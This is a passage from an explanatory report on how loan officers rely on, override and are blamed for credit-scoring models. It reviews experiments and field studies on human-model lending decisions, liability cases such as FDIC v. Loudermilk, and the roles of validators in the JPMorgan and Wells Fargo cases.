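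The cut-off has to be right, and results were poor at 30 and 70. It was 50 in this test because both kinds of mistake cost participants 10 cents. At the bank in the example, a default costs eight times what a good loan earns, so the message would have to switch at about 89%. A cut-off of 50 there would push officers to approve far too many people.

Participants differed a good deal in how much they relied on the model. The signal at 50 raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points compared with no help, and women's by 2.6. Less experienced participants did about eight points worse than experienced ones when they worked alone, and the model's help closed about half of that gap. When Dreyfuss and Hoong offered participants a choice of help at the end, 35 of the 149 chose none.

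Dreyfuss and Hoong designed the experiment so that participants had no information beyond the model's. Participants could not telephone an applicant or ask about an odd entry, which may be what officers do best. The experiment therefore shows how officers handle advice that is better than their own judgement, but not how often they get such advice at work.

### Showing officers the model's reasons

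*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which loan evaluators worked on applications together with an algorithm. Evaluators had either limited or extensive information about the applicants, and either could or could not see the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and algorithm together made better decisions than either made alone, though the advantage varied among these four conditions.

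ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview with Lu from Arizona State University, describes the officers as "encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations. The researchers changed what the evaluators could see and did not tell them to disagree, although that phrase could suggest they did. According to Lu, showing the reasons did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but it made their disagreements more likely to be right. In the terms used above, c + s stayed about the same and c − s rose.

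Evaluators did best when they overrode recommendations whose reasons seemed to contradict each other, such as a hypothetical refusal that lists an applicant's income as both a strength and a weakness. Disagreeing with the algorithm too often made decisions worse. Lu said the algorithm was already highly accurate and the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections.

Wang and colleagues also found that evaluators disagreed more with the algorithm when their decision process differed from the algorithm's, but that this difference did not itself improve the results. A bank would therefore gain little from choosing officers simply because their decision process differs from its model's.

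Together, the evaluators and the algorithm refused fewer applicants who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who would default. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report a similar field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators there made the best decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations, and the combination also reduced gender bias.

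Banks should be careful before asking loan officers to check model explanations for contradictions. Methods such as SHAP can explain the same decision differently from one run to the next, so an officer might find a contradiction that comes from the explanation software and override a sound recommendation.

### Officers who overruled the model's refusals

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from ordinary lending. It studies a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, where loan officers made the decisions until 2020 and a model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back, partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24% and the model could no longer cover high risks by charging more.

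The model, built with methods such as gradient boosting, uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve an application, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. The application then goes to a randomly chosen officer, who talks with the applicant online for about 30 minutes, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 61% of them. The officers also changed the terms.

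| Average | Model's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Estimated profit per loan | 12,109 yuan | 13,153 yuan |

These officers are very unlikely to have deferred too much to the model. Chen and colleagues estimate that they earned the company about 9% more profit on average, though they approved 27% more credit to do so. But the officers' changes reduced profit in about 43% of the loans, and the worst changes lost far more than the best ones gained.

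Nobody can observe what would have happened on the model's terms, so the 9% gain depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that each borrower would have been just as likely to default on those terms as on the officer's. Liu (2026), in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, calls this the most troubling assumption. If an officer raises a loan from 100,000 to 160,000 yuan and the borrower defaults because the debt is too big, the calculation assumes the 100,000-yuan loan would have defaulted too, so it understates the harm the officer did.

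Chen and colleagues have a partial answer. Their results held among loans with a low likelihood of default, and the company nearly always gets back at least what it lent. Its collectors pressure borrowers through the borrowers' relatives and business contacts, and China has no personal bankruptcy. A lender elsewhere could not count on this, so the officers' larger and cheaper loans might look much worse at a US bank.

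Liu also points out that the sample contains only approved loans, so it leaves out applications that the model would have approved but an officer refused. The company told Chen and colleagues that this rarely happens, but they could not check because Chinese privacy law did not allow the company to keep information on rejected applicants. Liu suggested that the company report how many there were. Below 5% the gap would matter little, but at 20% to 30% the findings on when officers help would need stronger warnings.

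### Earlier experiments

Earlier research mostly asked whether people or machines decided better, or what happened when people had more freedom to depart from a machine.

Jansen and colleagues studied a large US car lender that introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and sent each application at random to the machine or to its human underwriters. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships produced some 140,000 loans. The machine's loans defaulted less often, earned 10.2% more profit and carried interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher than the underwriters' loans. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, according to the version of the study published in 2025.

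The trial assigned applications at random, so it is strong evidence on whether human underwriters or full automation made better decisions. Because it compared the two as alternatives, it cannot show whether officers defer to machines.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 lenders who used credit scores and recommended credit limits from the same platform. The lenders were trade creditors, companies that let business customers pay later for goods. The researchers gave half of them, chosen at random, a slider for adjusting the limits and told them to use their expertise and private information. That half then departed from the recommendations by an extra 18% compared with the others.

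The added freedom reduced credit risk only among private companies with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. It made no clear difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, lenders with the slider took on worse credit risks but won more orders. This could be a reasonable trade for a supplier, but a bank has less reason to accept it because it earns only interest on the extra lending.

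In Liu's earlier study of a Chinese lender, officers used fewer facts than the model but added information from outside the coded data. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the officers also tended to combine facts in simple linear ways and gave too much weight to whatever stood out.

Only some of this evidence comes from real lending.

| Who decided | Real credit? | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
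| 149 US loan specialists | No, a paid test with past applications | Staff with different signals, and the model alone | Model alone did best |
| Loan evaluators and an algorithm | Field experiment with loan applications | Together, and each alone | Together did best |
| 24 officers at a Chinese lender | Yes, but the model's profit is an estimate | Officers' terms and the model's | Small average gain for officers |
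| Underwriters at a US car lender | Yes, with applications divided at random | Human underwriters and the machine | Machine did better |
| 428 trade creditors | Yes, but suppliers' credit, not bank loans | More and less freedom to adjust | Gain only with very opaque customers |
| Officers in Liu's earlier study | Yes, but the model's results are simulated | Officers and a model | Model better with data; officers added information |

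### What makes officers better or worse than the model?

Chen and colleagues used the officers' written reasons and the company's records to find out when officers added value. The table converts their main estimates into yuan of profit per 100,000 yuan borrowed. Each figure compares loans with the feature to loans without it.

| Feature of the loan | Change in what the officer added |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that the family would help to repay | +460 |
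| Officer explained a lawsuit or an odd cash flow | +440 |
| Officer wrote unusually long comments | +370 |
| Officer was working at a peak hour | −230 |
| Officer was working close to a national holiday | −380 |
| Officer asked for data the model had already processed | −480 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in the number of approvals | −700 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1,000 |
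| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1,470 |

#### Information the model lacks

The first two gains came from facts that are hard to put in a database. One officer wrote that a borrower's debts had risen because of a house renovation, which was now finished. A model using only the rising debt would have overestimated the borrower's risk.

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), the academic paper from HIIG's project on German lenders, reports similar cases from a roundtable with 13 experts and interviews with 19. An adviser described a couple in which the man had taken severance pay shortly before retirement. The money was enough to last the ten months until his pension started, but the system would have registered only that he had no income. The paper proposes recognising "special case handling" as a distinct role for the people who oversee automated decisions.

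The German couple's case was unusual but not complicated, since it was simple once somebody knew about the severance pay. A borrower with loans from several lenders is complicated because the data contain many facts to combine. Officers at the Chinese lender did worst with such borrowers. Jansen and colleagues likewise found that the machine's lead grew on loans whose outcome was harder to predict.

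This may also explain why human judgement helped the suppliers Costello and colleagues studied with their most opaque customers but did not help the car lender with its hardest applications. A supplier may have dealt with a customer for years. The car lender's underwriters judged applications sent in by dealers, and probably had little information beyond what the model used.

Personal impressions can mislead too. An adviser told Züger and colleagues about credit staff who turned away a sound business because another company in its industry had once defaulted. At the Chinese lender, loans that officers made on the basis of a shared home town did worse, even though the connection might have given them useful local knowledge. Chen and colleagues attribute the worse results to favouritism.

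#### Limited attention and pay tied to volume

The Chinese lender had put up a large screen showing officers how many loans their colleagues had approved that day. Officers who had fallen behind made changes that were less profitable, presumably because they wanted to catch up.

The car lender's underwriters showed the effects of the same pressure near one lending limit. The company required exceptions and higher rates for high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters were competing with other lenders for loans and approved many risky borrowers just below this limit. Three years later, the machine's loans just below the limit had a default rate eight percentage points (38%) lower than the underwriters' loans. The machine's profit advantage was also much larger there, at about 28%.

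Paying officers for loan quality helps with some problems but not others. On 1 July 2024 the Chinese lender began judging officers equally on the number of loans they approved and the default rate of loans from the previous 12 months. Afterwards, what officers learned about business prospects and family support added more value, and shared home towns no longer did clear harm. But pressure from colleagues, fatigue and unnecessary second-guessing of the model all did more damage than before. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers with more at stake relied less on the model.

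The change in pay may not be the only reason for these shifts. At about the same time, the company separated its lending department from the department that found borrowers. Both had been under the same manager.

### Could over-reliance go unnoticed?

Most of these studies could not have found over-reliance even if it was common. Chen and colleagues measured the difference in profit between an officer's terms and the model's, so an officer who copies the model's recommendation scores zero, however good or bad it is. At peak hours this difference fell by 230 yuan per 100,000 borrowed, about as much as officers add on average (209 yuan). Busy officers may have made worse changes to the model's terms or stopped making changes.

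Dreyfuss and Hoong's participants had no information they could have used to tell when the model was wrong. The car-loan trial compared decisions made separately by people and by the machine. Wang and colleagues' experiment had the best chance of detecting over-reliance, because its evaluators could correct the algorithm and sometimes did.

Conditions in a real bank may encourage more deference than these experiments did. Züger and colleagues report that staff who fear serious consequences for a wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation. They also found that even people who worked closely with a simple rule-based system sometimes overestimated what it could do. These findings come from interviews, so they show what staff believed about their work, not how often they missed a mistake. Front-desk staff are not normally allowed to change a red light, so a wrong refusal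 in those cases results from the bank's policy rather than the adviser's automation bias.

A very good model may make loan officers less careful. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's work on recruiters, sets out a theory that people have less reason to make an effort when the AI is better, so an excellent algorithm can lead to worse joint decisions than a mediocre one. Suppose a loan officer spends ten minutes checking each file. If one recommendation in five is wrong, the officer comes across an error about every 50 minutes. If one in 50 is wrong, it takes more than eight hours, and many officers will have stopped looking by then.

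A loan officer is a weak safeguard against rare errors in a good model. Nothing on the wrong scores Equifax issued in 2022 showed that a server was using the wrong date. To catch the error, an officer would have had to compare a score with the rest of the credit file and doubt it, after years in which trusting scores had been sensible.

### Which designs help?

The best design depends on whether the officer can learn anything that isn't in the model's data. Where officers only reread the same data, Dreyfuss and Hoong's results favour giving them a plain yes-or-no recommendation with the right cut-off, or having no human review at all. If officers talk to applicants, a bank should want them to depart from the model sometimes, and the hard part is getting them to do so in the right cases.

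Banks already simplify signals. The German traffic lights reduce a score to three colours, and Fannie Mae's underwriting software sorts applications into a few categories. Dreyfuss and Hoong offer a way to choose where the categories should begin and end. A bank that sets the boundaries by habit may get no benefit, just as their participants got none from the signals at 30 and 70.

Signals could also differ from officer to officer. From past decisions, Dreyfuss and Hoong estimated that about 45% of their participants would do better with a cut-off other than 50, and that giving each person the best one would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a second experiment to test signals adapted to individual underwriters.

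Another idea is to have officers form their own view before they see the model's recommendation. Dreyfuss and Hoong randomized the order and found that it made no systematic difference to the decisions. But their participants tended to ignore the model, and the order might matter more for officers who follow it too readily.

Züger and colleagues recommend that systems be able to pass uncertain cases to a person, as the yellow light does. Officers then spend their time on the least certain predictions instead of looking for one error in 50 files. But a model can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction. In the example, the model gave self-employed borrowers the same low probability of default as everyone else, so most of them would have received a green light. A bank also needs a rule that sends unfamiliar kinds of borrower to an officer, whatever their score.

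The researchers also want banks to let staff take a case out of the system when its forms cannot describe the applicant's situation, and to have someone who understands the whole process and explains it to colleagues. Workload also matters. Officers at the Chinese lender added less value between 10 and 11 in the morning and between 4 and 5 in the afternoon, when approvals peaked. Spreading applications more evenly through the day would cost little.

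A bank can measure how much its officers rely on the model without waiting for more research. For a random sample of the cases it refers to staff, it can have the officer record a decision before seeing the model's recommendation and again afterwards. Suppose an officer refuses an applicant because of something said on the telephone, then approves the loan after seeing a favourable score, and the borrower defaults. One such case could be bad luck, but if borrowers in 50 such cases default much more often than the model predicted, the officer has been giving up useful information. A bank that tracked only how often officers agreed with the model would have counted all 50 as good cooperation.

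## Should the officer who signed the loan be blamed?

Suppose one loan officer signed 100 of the 2,000 loans to self-employed borrowers in the example, following the model's recommendation each time. Those 100 loans account for about $90,000 of the $1.8 million that the bank lost by using its model on a new kind of borrower. The officer is the easiest person to blame, because their name is on every file. Whether that is fair depends on what the officer knew and could have done. Similarly, when bankers approve bad loans, US courts look mainly at how they reached the decision and much less at how it turned out.

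### When is blame fair?

A default does not prove that anyone made a mistake. If a model correctly estimates that 50 borrowers each have a 4% chance of defaulting, and an officer approves them all, the chance that at least one will default is 87%. Blaming the officer seems fair only if most of the following conditions hold.

| Condition | What to ask | The officer with 100 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Did the officer know, or could they easily have found out, that the recommendation was doubtful? | Nobody had said that the training data contained few self-employed people |
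| Authority | Could the officer refuse the loan? | Yes, if the bank's policy left these cases to staff |
| Time | Was there time to study the file? | At 60 files in an eight-hour day, eight minutes each |
| Training | Did the officer understand what the model could and could not judge? | Probably not |
| A real alternative | Could the officer ask for more documents or pass the case on without suffering for it? | Depends on sales targets and on the manager |

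Züger and colleagues argue that nobody should have to accept liability for a decision they have no means to influence. By that standard, it would be unfair to blame the German front-desk staff for a clear red or green light. It would be much fairer to blame the risk analysts, who had wide discretion in deciding the yellow cases. Even so, HIIG recommends regular training for the analysts in particular, so that they understand the systems and can question their limits.

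The conditions for blame can be met to different degrees. An officer with eight minutes per file can't be expected to reconstruct a business's accounts but should still notice that the file contains no proof of income.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems can serve a similar purpose to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had little control, and the system's reputation survives.

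One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so the operators judged the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident.

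Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But they acted on wrong information, and managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging and had cut corners on testing valves. Aviation has a similar mismatch between control and responsibility. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, yet the pilots are legally responsible for it throughout.

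Like the operators, a loan officer sees the system's output (a score and a recommendation) but not the training data or the validation report. If the bank dismisses the officer and keeps the model, the next officer will sign the same kind of loan. The bank will have dealt with $90,000 of the loss but not the cause of the other $1.71 million.

Elish's cases show how this can happen but not how often. The evidence from lending is mixed. Regulators named no individual employee as responsible in the Wells Fargo and Earnest cases, and the 23 people Credit Suisse disciplined included both senior managers and junior staff. But these cases were public, and a bank can dismiss a loan officer over a few bad loans without leaving a public record.

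### Why someone should answer for each loan

If no one is responsible for a loan, no one has much reason to check it. *Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion* (Gsenger and Strle, 2021), a review of research on automated decisions and credit scoring, lists shared responsibility as one cause of automation bias. People tend to do less when they share work, and they may treat the machine as a colleague who has already checked. Applicants also need a person who can explain a refusal and correct it.

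The crumple-zone argument is also weaker for many loan officers than for a reactor crew. An officer usually has hours or days to decide and can phone the applicant or ask for a tax return, so a bank has good reason to expect officers to look for facts that the model lacks. Suppose an applicant says on the phone that their largest client has just left, a fact missing from the model's data. An officer who approves the loan without following up is at fault, even if the model was also wrong about self-employed people in general.

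Both arguments can be right, because an officer can be answerable for a loan without being at fault for it. A bank can require an officer to explain every decision and still punish only the careless ones. The officer with 100 loans should be able to say why each one looked sound. If the officer relied on the model because the bank had approved it for these borrowers, and nothing in the files contradicted it, the bank should question the model owner instead.

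### How blame changes an officer's decisions

Penalties also affect future loans, because officers learn which mistakes their employer punishes. Let F be the penalty for following a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, O the penalty for an override that turns out to be wrong, and q the probability the officer assigns to the recommendation being wrong.

expected penalty for following = q × F

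expected penalty for overriding = (1 − q) × O

An officer who wants to keep the expected penalty low overrides only if the second amount is smaller than the first, which means

q > O / (O + F)

| Penalties | How sure the officer must be before overriding |
|---|---|
| A wrong override costs a quarter as much as wrongly following (O = F/4) | 20% |
| Both cost the same (O = F) | 50% |
| A wrong override costs four times as much (O = 4F) | 80% |
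| Wrongly following costs nothing (F = 0) | Never overrides |

Suppose an officer loses $2,000 of bonus for wrongly overriding the model and $500 for wrongly following it. An officer who is 70% sure the model is wrong expects to lose $350 by following it and $600 by overriding it, so the officer follows a recommendation he or she thinks is probably wrong.

When the model recommends approval, following it costs the bank $12,000 if the borrower defaults, while refusing a borrower who would have repaid costs $1,500 in lost earnings. The officer should therefore refuse anyone who seems more than 11% likely to default ($1,500 / $13,500). With a threshold of 80%, the officer would approve an applicant with an even chance of defaulting, and the bank would lose $5,250 on average compared with refusing.

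For recommended refusals, the costs are reversed and the threshold is 89%. A bank that punishes wrong overrides four times as heavily therefore gives its officers roughly the right incentive on refusals but a very bad one on approvals. It would do better to set different penalties for the two kinds of override.

That 89% counts only the bank's money and leaves out the harm to an applicant who would have repaid but was refused. In practice the applicant's position is even worse, because the bank rarely discovers mistaken refusals. If a wrong refusal goes undiscovered, the officer who followed it faces no penalty (F = 0), while a default on a loan approved against the model's advice is visible. An officer who cares only about penalties would therefore never overturn a wrong refusal.

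Having to justify an override can have the same effect. Gsenger and Strle cite research on police officers who take the patrol route an algorithm recommends because they would have to explain taking a different one. Suppose both penalties are $500 and writing the explanation costs the officer the equivalent of $100 in time and trouble, whether or not the override is right. The threshold for overriding then rises from 50% to 60%. Banks need written reasons to learn whether overrides work, but they should keep the form short and sometimes ask officers who followed the model for their reasons too.

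The calculation ignores that officers have consciences, that they misjudge their own certainty, and that some enjoy being right when the model is wrong. Pay can also encourage officers to go against the model. The Chinese officers who approved thousands of applicants against the model's advice worked for a lender that displayed their approval counts on a large screen, so following a refusal meant missing a chance to raise their count. But the prediction fits what Züger and colleagues reported about staff who fear the consequences of a mistake.

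### Do people blame those who reject a machine's advice?

Experiments in medicine suggest that people sometimes blame a professional less for following an AI's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to act as jurors in a case where a doctor's choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who accepted it less harshly than doctors who rejected it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, participants showed no similar leniency toward doctors who rejected it.

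In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a problem on a scan. They sided with the patient more often if an AI system had flagged the problem than if the AI had missed it too.

Jurors seem to blame people more for overriding a machine's advice than for following it when the advice looks normal or turns out to be right. A loan officer might expect the same after approving an applicant against the model's advice. But this evidence comes from short, hypothetical written cases about injured patients, and jurors may feel differently about a bank that lost money. Credit also has no close equivalent of a standard dose, unless the bank's own lending policy counts as one.

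### When does the FDIC sue bankers over bad loans?

A loan officer at a working bank answers mostly to the employer, and in serious cases to regulators. When a bank fails, the FDIC winds it up as receiver and can sue people whose carelessness cost the bank money. By 26 October 2015 the FDIC had filed 108 such suits against 826 directors and officers, according to the law-firm article *FDIC-R Professional Liability Lawsuits*. Very few reached a jury.

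In its 1992 *Statement Concerning the Responsibilities of Bank Directors and Officers*, the FDIC promised not to sue those who make reasonable business judgments after informing themselves fully and deliberating properly. It does sue over loans that directors knew, or had reason to know, were badly underwritten, and it sues officers who ignored the bank's lending policies. Its examples of bad underwriting include lending without adequate financial information and lending to someone who clearly could not pay. The FDIC sues only when it expects to recover more than the case costs, so it probably doesn't sue most people who sign $20,000 loans.

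Under federal law, the FDIC can recover for gross negligence, an extreme lack of care, in every state. Where state law is stricter, it can also sue for ordinary negligence. How strict state law is depends largely on the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess honest, informed business decisions that turn out badly.

In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Loudermilk et al* (2014), Justice Blackwell wrote for the Georgia Supreme Court that the business judgment rule protects bankers from claims that a decision was unwise, but not from claims about how they made it. Bankers can be liable for ordinary negligence if they decided without deliberating or without taking reasonable care to learn the facts. The court measured their care against that of ordinarily prudent officers and directors of a similar bank, a lower standard than the care people take with their own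 property. It also presumed that they had acted properly until the FDIC proved otherwise.

Georgia's rule covers officers as well as directors, but California's does not. In a case that followed the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that officers in California face an ordinary negligence standard (*Order Granting FDIC's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, 2026). The judge cited half a dozen earlier rulings that agreed, including one from the FDIC's suit against officers of IndyMac, a California lender that failed in July 2008.

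That exposure can be large. In December 2012 a jury found three executives of IndyMac's homebuilder-lending division negligent over all 23 loans at issue and awarded the FDIC $168.8 million (The D&O Diary, *FDIC Wins $168.8 Million Jury Verdict Against Former IndyMac Officers*, 2012). The FDIC's lawyers argued that the three had broken safety standards to earn bonuses for lending more (Los Angeles Times, *Former IndyMac execs told to pay FDIC $169 million*, 2012). The FDIC also said that the division had turned to smaller builders, who were less sensitive to price, without the controls this business needed (American Banker, *FDIC Prevails in Suit Blaming IndyMac Execs for Construction Losses*). The bank in the example did something similar with the self-employed. But the IndyMac defendants were the division's chief executive, chief lending officer and chief credit officer, who had the authority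 to change the policy.

The FDIC still sues executives and directors of failed banks. In January 2025 it sued 17 former executives and directors of Silicon Valley Bank for billions of dollars, over interest-rate risk rather than loans (Claims Journal, 2025). A judge let the suit go ahead that October (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank’s Failure*, 2025).

### Who pays when a committee approved the loan?

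The Georgia case also settled how to divide the fault. Buckhead Community Bank's directors wanted to make it a "billion dollar bank" and expanded its lending quickly. The bank failed in late 2009, and the FDIC sued nine former directors and officers over ten commercial property loans, which it said had cost the bank nearly $22 million. The jury found negligence in four of the ten loans and awarded $4,986,993, according to Justia's summary and copy of a later ruling, *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Loudermilk* (2019).

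A committee approved the bank's larger loans. The lending officer sent each member a packet about the loan a day or so before the weekly meeting. Three votes were enough for approval, but any member could veto a loan, even without attending. Some packets were poor. One valued land as if it had been rezoned when it had not, and another listed country club memberships but left out facts about the borrowers' creditworthiness.

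Under Georgia law, each wrongdoer normally pays only for their own percentage of fault. The directors asked for that treatment, but a federal appeals court refused and held them jointly and severally liable for the whole sum. In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. R. Charles Loudermilk, Sr* (2019), Judge Tjoflat reasoned that every member had received the same packet and had the same power to stop the loan, so any percentages would have been guesswork. He suggested that the liable directors could share the cost equally. If six members owed $3 million and the richest paid it all, that member could ask the other five for $500,000 each.

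Members who had missed the meeting were liable too, because they had not used their veto. Under similar rules, a manager who supervises automatic approvals and has the power to halt them might be treated as approving a loan by doing nothing.

The jury treated one lending officer differently, finding him liable for only one of the four negligent loans, the one he had presented to the committee. He was not a committee member, although he had presented half of the ten loans.

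Alston & Bird (2016), the directors' law firm, objected that all ten loans had gone through the same process. The firm argued that if the jury accepted that process for six loans, it must have judged the other four on their wisdom, which the business judgment rule forbids. This is a reasonable worry about how juries behave, but the packets had different flaws, so the jury could also have decided that the directors should have asked more questions about some loans than others.

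The directors also wanted to show that the recession had caused the losses. The trial judge excluded this evidence, and the appeals court upheld the exclusion because the directors had withdrawn that defence and never challenged the order that followed. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that bankers must pay for losses that a recession caused. The officer in the example could still try to show that the economy caused some of the defaults.

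### Would relying on a model be a defence?

Georgia law lets bank officers and directors rely in good faith on reports from outside experts or from employees they reasonably believe to be competent, unless they know something that makes that reliance unwarranted. The Loudermilk rulings did not deal with credit models, but a model's score is arguably a report from the bank's developers or vendor. A validator's approval would help show that relying on the score was reasonable.

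If courts accepted that argument, the officer's position would depend on conduct.

| What the officer did | Likely result under Georgia's test |
|---|---|
| Read the file, had no reason to doubt a validated model, and approved | Protected, even if the borrower defaulted |
| Approved without opening the file | At risk, because the officer exercised no judgment |
| Learned that the applicant had lost their main client, and approved because the score was high | At risk, because the officer knew something that undermined the score |
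| Overrode the model after checking the facts and recording the reasons | Protected, even if the override was a mistake |

The same test applies whether an officer follows the model or overrides it. A bank that used this test would punish only careless decisions, which would remove the incentive to follow recommendations that officers believe are wrong. In California the business judgment rule would not protect an officer, but the FDIC would still have to prove carelessness.

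Fault would probably be easier to divide than it was at Buckhead, because a loan officer, a model owner and a vendor have different information and powers. A jury can use those differences to assign percentages. Georgia's statute also requires juries to consider the fault of people and companies who are not defendants. An officer could therefore blame the vendor or a validator who missed the problem, but not the model itself, because it is neither a person nor a company.

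Suppose the bank sued the officer for negligence over a $12,000 default, and the jury put 40% of the fault on the bank, 30% on the vendor and 30% on the officer. The officer would owe $3,600. If the jury put half or more of the fault on the bank, the bank would get nothing.

An officer who argues for a small share of the blame has to say who deserves a larger one. The Buckhead directors shared lawyers, and Tjoflat criticised this as a conflict of interest, because each director would have gained from blaming the others. A loan officer whom the FDIC sues together with the managers who chose the model should therefore have a separate lawyer.

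## Are modellers, validators and auditors blamed for model failures?

A loan officer blamed for bad loans can in turn blame the people who built, tested and audited the model, but those people are rarely punished publicly for an honest mistake. In the best-documented US cases, regulators pursued individuals for allegedly hiding a problem, or for allegedly knowing about one and doing too little. Some of the penalties were later reduced to almost nothing.

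Three cases that did not involve lending models show what regulators expect of the people who build, check and audit such models, because the people involved did similar work. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades whose risk a faulty model had understated. Wells Fargo's risk and audit executives faced charges because staff had opened accounts without customers' consent. Two Sigma, an investment firm, failed to stop a researcher from altering the models behind its trades.

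### Why is a validator's job so awkward?

Validators look for faults, but business managers usually decide what to do about them. Effective challenge depends on validators having enough standing to get a model changed. Since April 2026, US guidance has included less on how to keep validators independent.

A validator's objection causes trouble immediately, but its benefit may never be seen. Suppose the validator in the example had stopped the bank from lending to the 2,000 self-employed borrowers. The model forecast that 4% of them would default. With $1,500 earned on each good loan and $12,000 lost on each default, managers would have expected a profit of about $1.9 million and blamed the validator for losing it. In fact 250 borrowers defaulted and the loans lost $375,000 overall, but nobody would have learned this if the bank had never made them.

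A validator who misses a fault in the model faces no criticism until borrowers default a year or two later. By then everyone knows which weakness mattered, so it looks more obvious than it did among the other items in the original review.

Time pressure makes mistakes more likely. Suppose five validators must review 100 models a year and each has 200 working days for reviews, which leaves ten days per model. If a thorough review of a gradient-boosted credit model takes 40 days, they have to neglect other models or cut the review short. A manager who wants to launch a product next month will prefer the short review.

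Another shortcut is to rerun the developer's own tests. Self-employed people made up 5% of the training data in the example. If they default at 12.5% and the model forecasts 4%, a test sample with the same mix has an overall default rate of 4.4%. A validator could easily attribute the extra 0.4 points to a slightly weaker economy. Splitting the results by type of work would reveal the error.

### JPMorgan's risk model

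JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. In early 2012 its London traders were building huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The office measured risk using value at risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a few days in every hundred. In late January it switched to a new VaR model, which roughly halved the reported risk and made it easier to stay within its risk limits.

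The new model ran on spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data from one to another. JPMorgan's validators, the Model Review Group, described this process as "error prone" and "not easily scalable", according to ISG's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013). They approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the office would automate the process.

The bank's internal investigation, published in January 2013, found that the office never completed the automation. According to a summary by Calleam, a project-management consultancy, the validators had no basis for expecting it to be ready in time, and neither they nor the office's risk staff checked whether it had been done. The model's creator also operated it and reported to the trading side.

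The traders stood to benefit from a quick approval. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the investigation on an email of 23 January 2012, in which the trader who supervised the modeller told him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The investigators found some evidence that the review group sped up its work as a result.

They also found that the spreadsheet divided each change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the change is 9.5% of the average but only 4.8% of the sum. The error halved the measured changes and lowered the VaR. As with Wells Fargo's mortgage tool, recalculating a few figures by hand would have caught it.

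The office's own risk managers offered little protection. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that some did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders, and that their new chief risk officer was still learning the job. According to Calleam's summary, the risk managers also saw themselves mainly as users of the model, with no responsibility for how it worked.

The modeller got the formula wrong, but the validators' mistake is more instructive. They had documented the weakness, then approved the model on a condition that nobody enforced. A bank can easily make the same mistake with a credit model. If a validator approves lending to the self-employed only up to 200 loans, someone has to count the loans and have the power to stop lending at 200.

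#### Who was penalised?

JPMorgan paid $1.02 billion to regulators, including $300 million to the OCC for inadequate oversight and other deficiencies, according to a case study by Henrico Dolfing (2024). The head of its Chief Investment Office, Ina Drew, resigned and gave up about two years' pay.

The cases against individuals were about hiding losses or failing to keep regulators informed. US prosecutors charged two London employees with overstating the value of the trades to conceal losses, but dropped the charges in 2017. In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined their boss, Achilles Macris, £792,900 for not being open with it about the portfolio's problems. No regulator appears to have publicly penalised the modeller or any member of the Model Review Group.

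The validators may have escaped blame partly because the model did not choose the trades. Traders and their managers had other signs of danger, so it is hard to estimate how much of the $6 billion loss the model caused. A credit model that approves loans automatically causes losses more directly, so its validators might find it harder to avoid blame.

### Wells Fargo's risk officer and auditors

Under pressure to meet sales goals, thousands of Wells Fargo employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The OCC brought cases against 11 former executives, and eight of them settled by 2023. The other three held control roles: Claudia Russ Anderson, the risk officer for the retail division; David Julian, the chief auditor; and Paul McLinko, who oversaw audits of that division. In January 2025, after a 38-day hearing, the acting comptroller, Michael Hsu, ruled against all three.

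#### Speaking up

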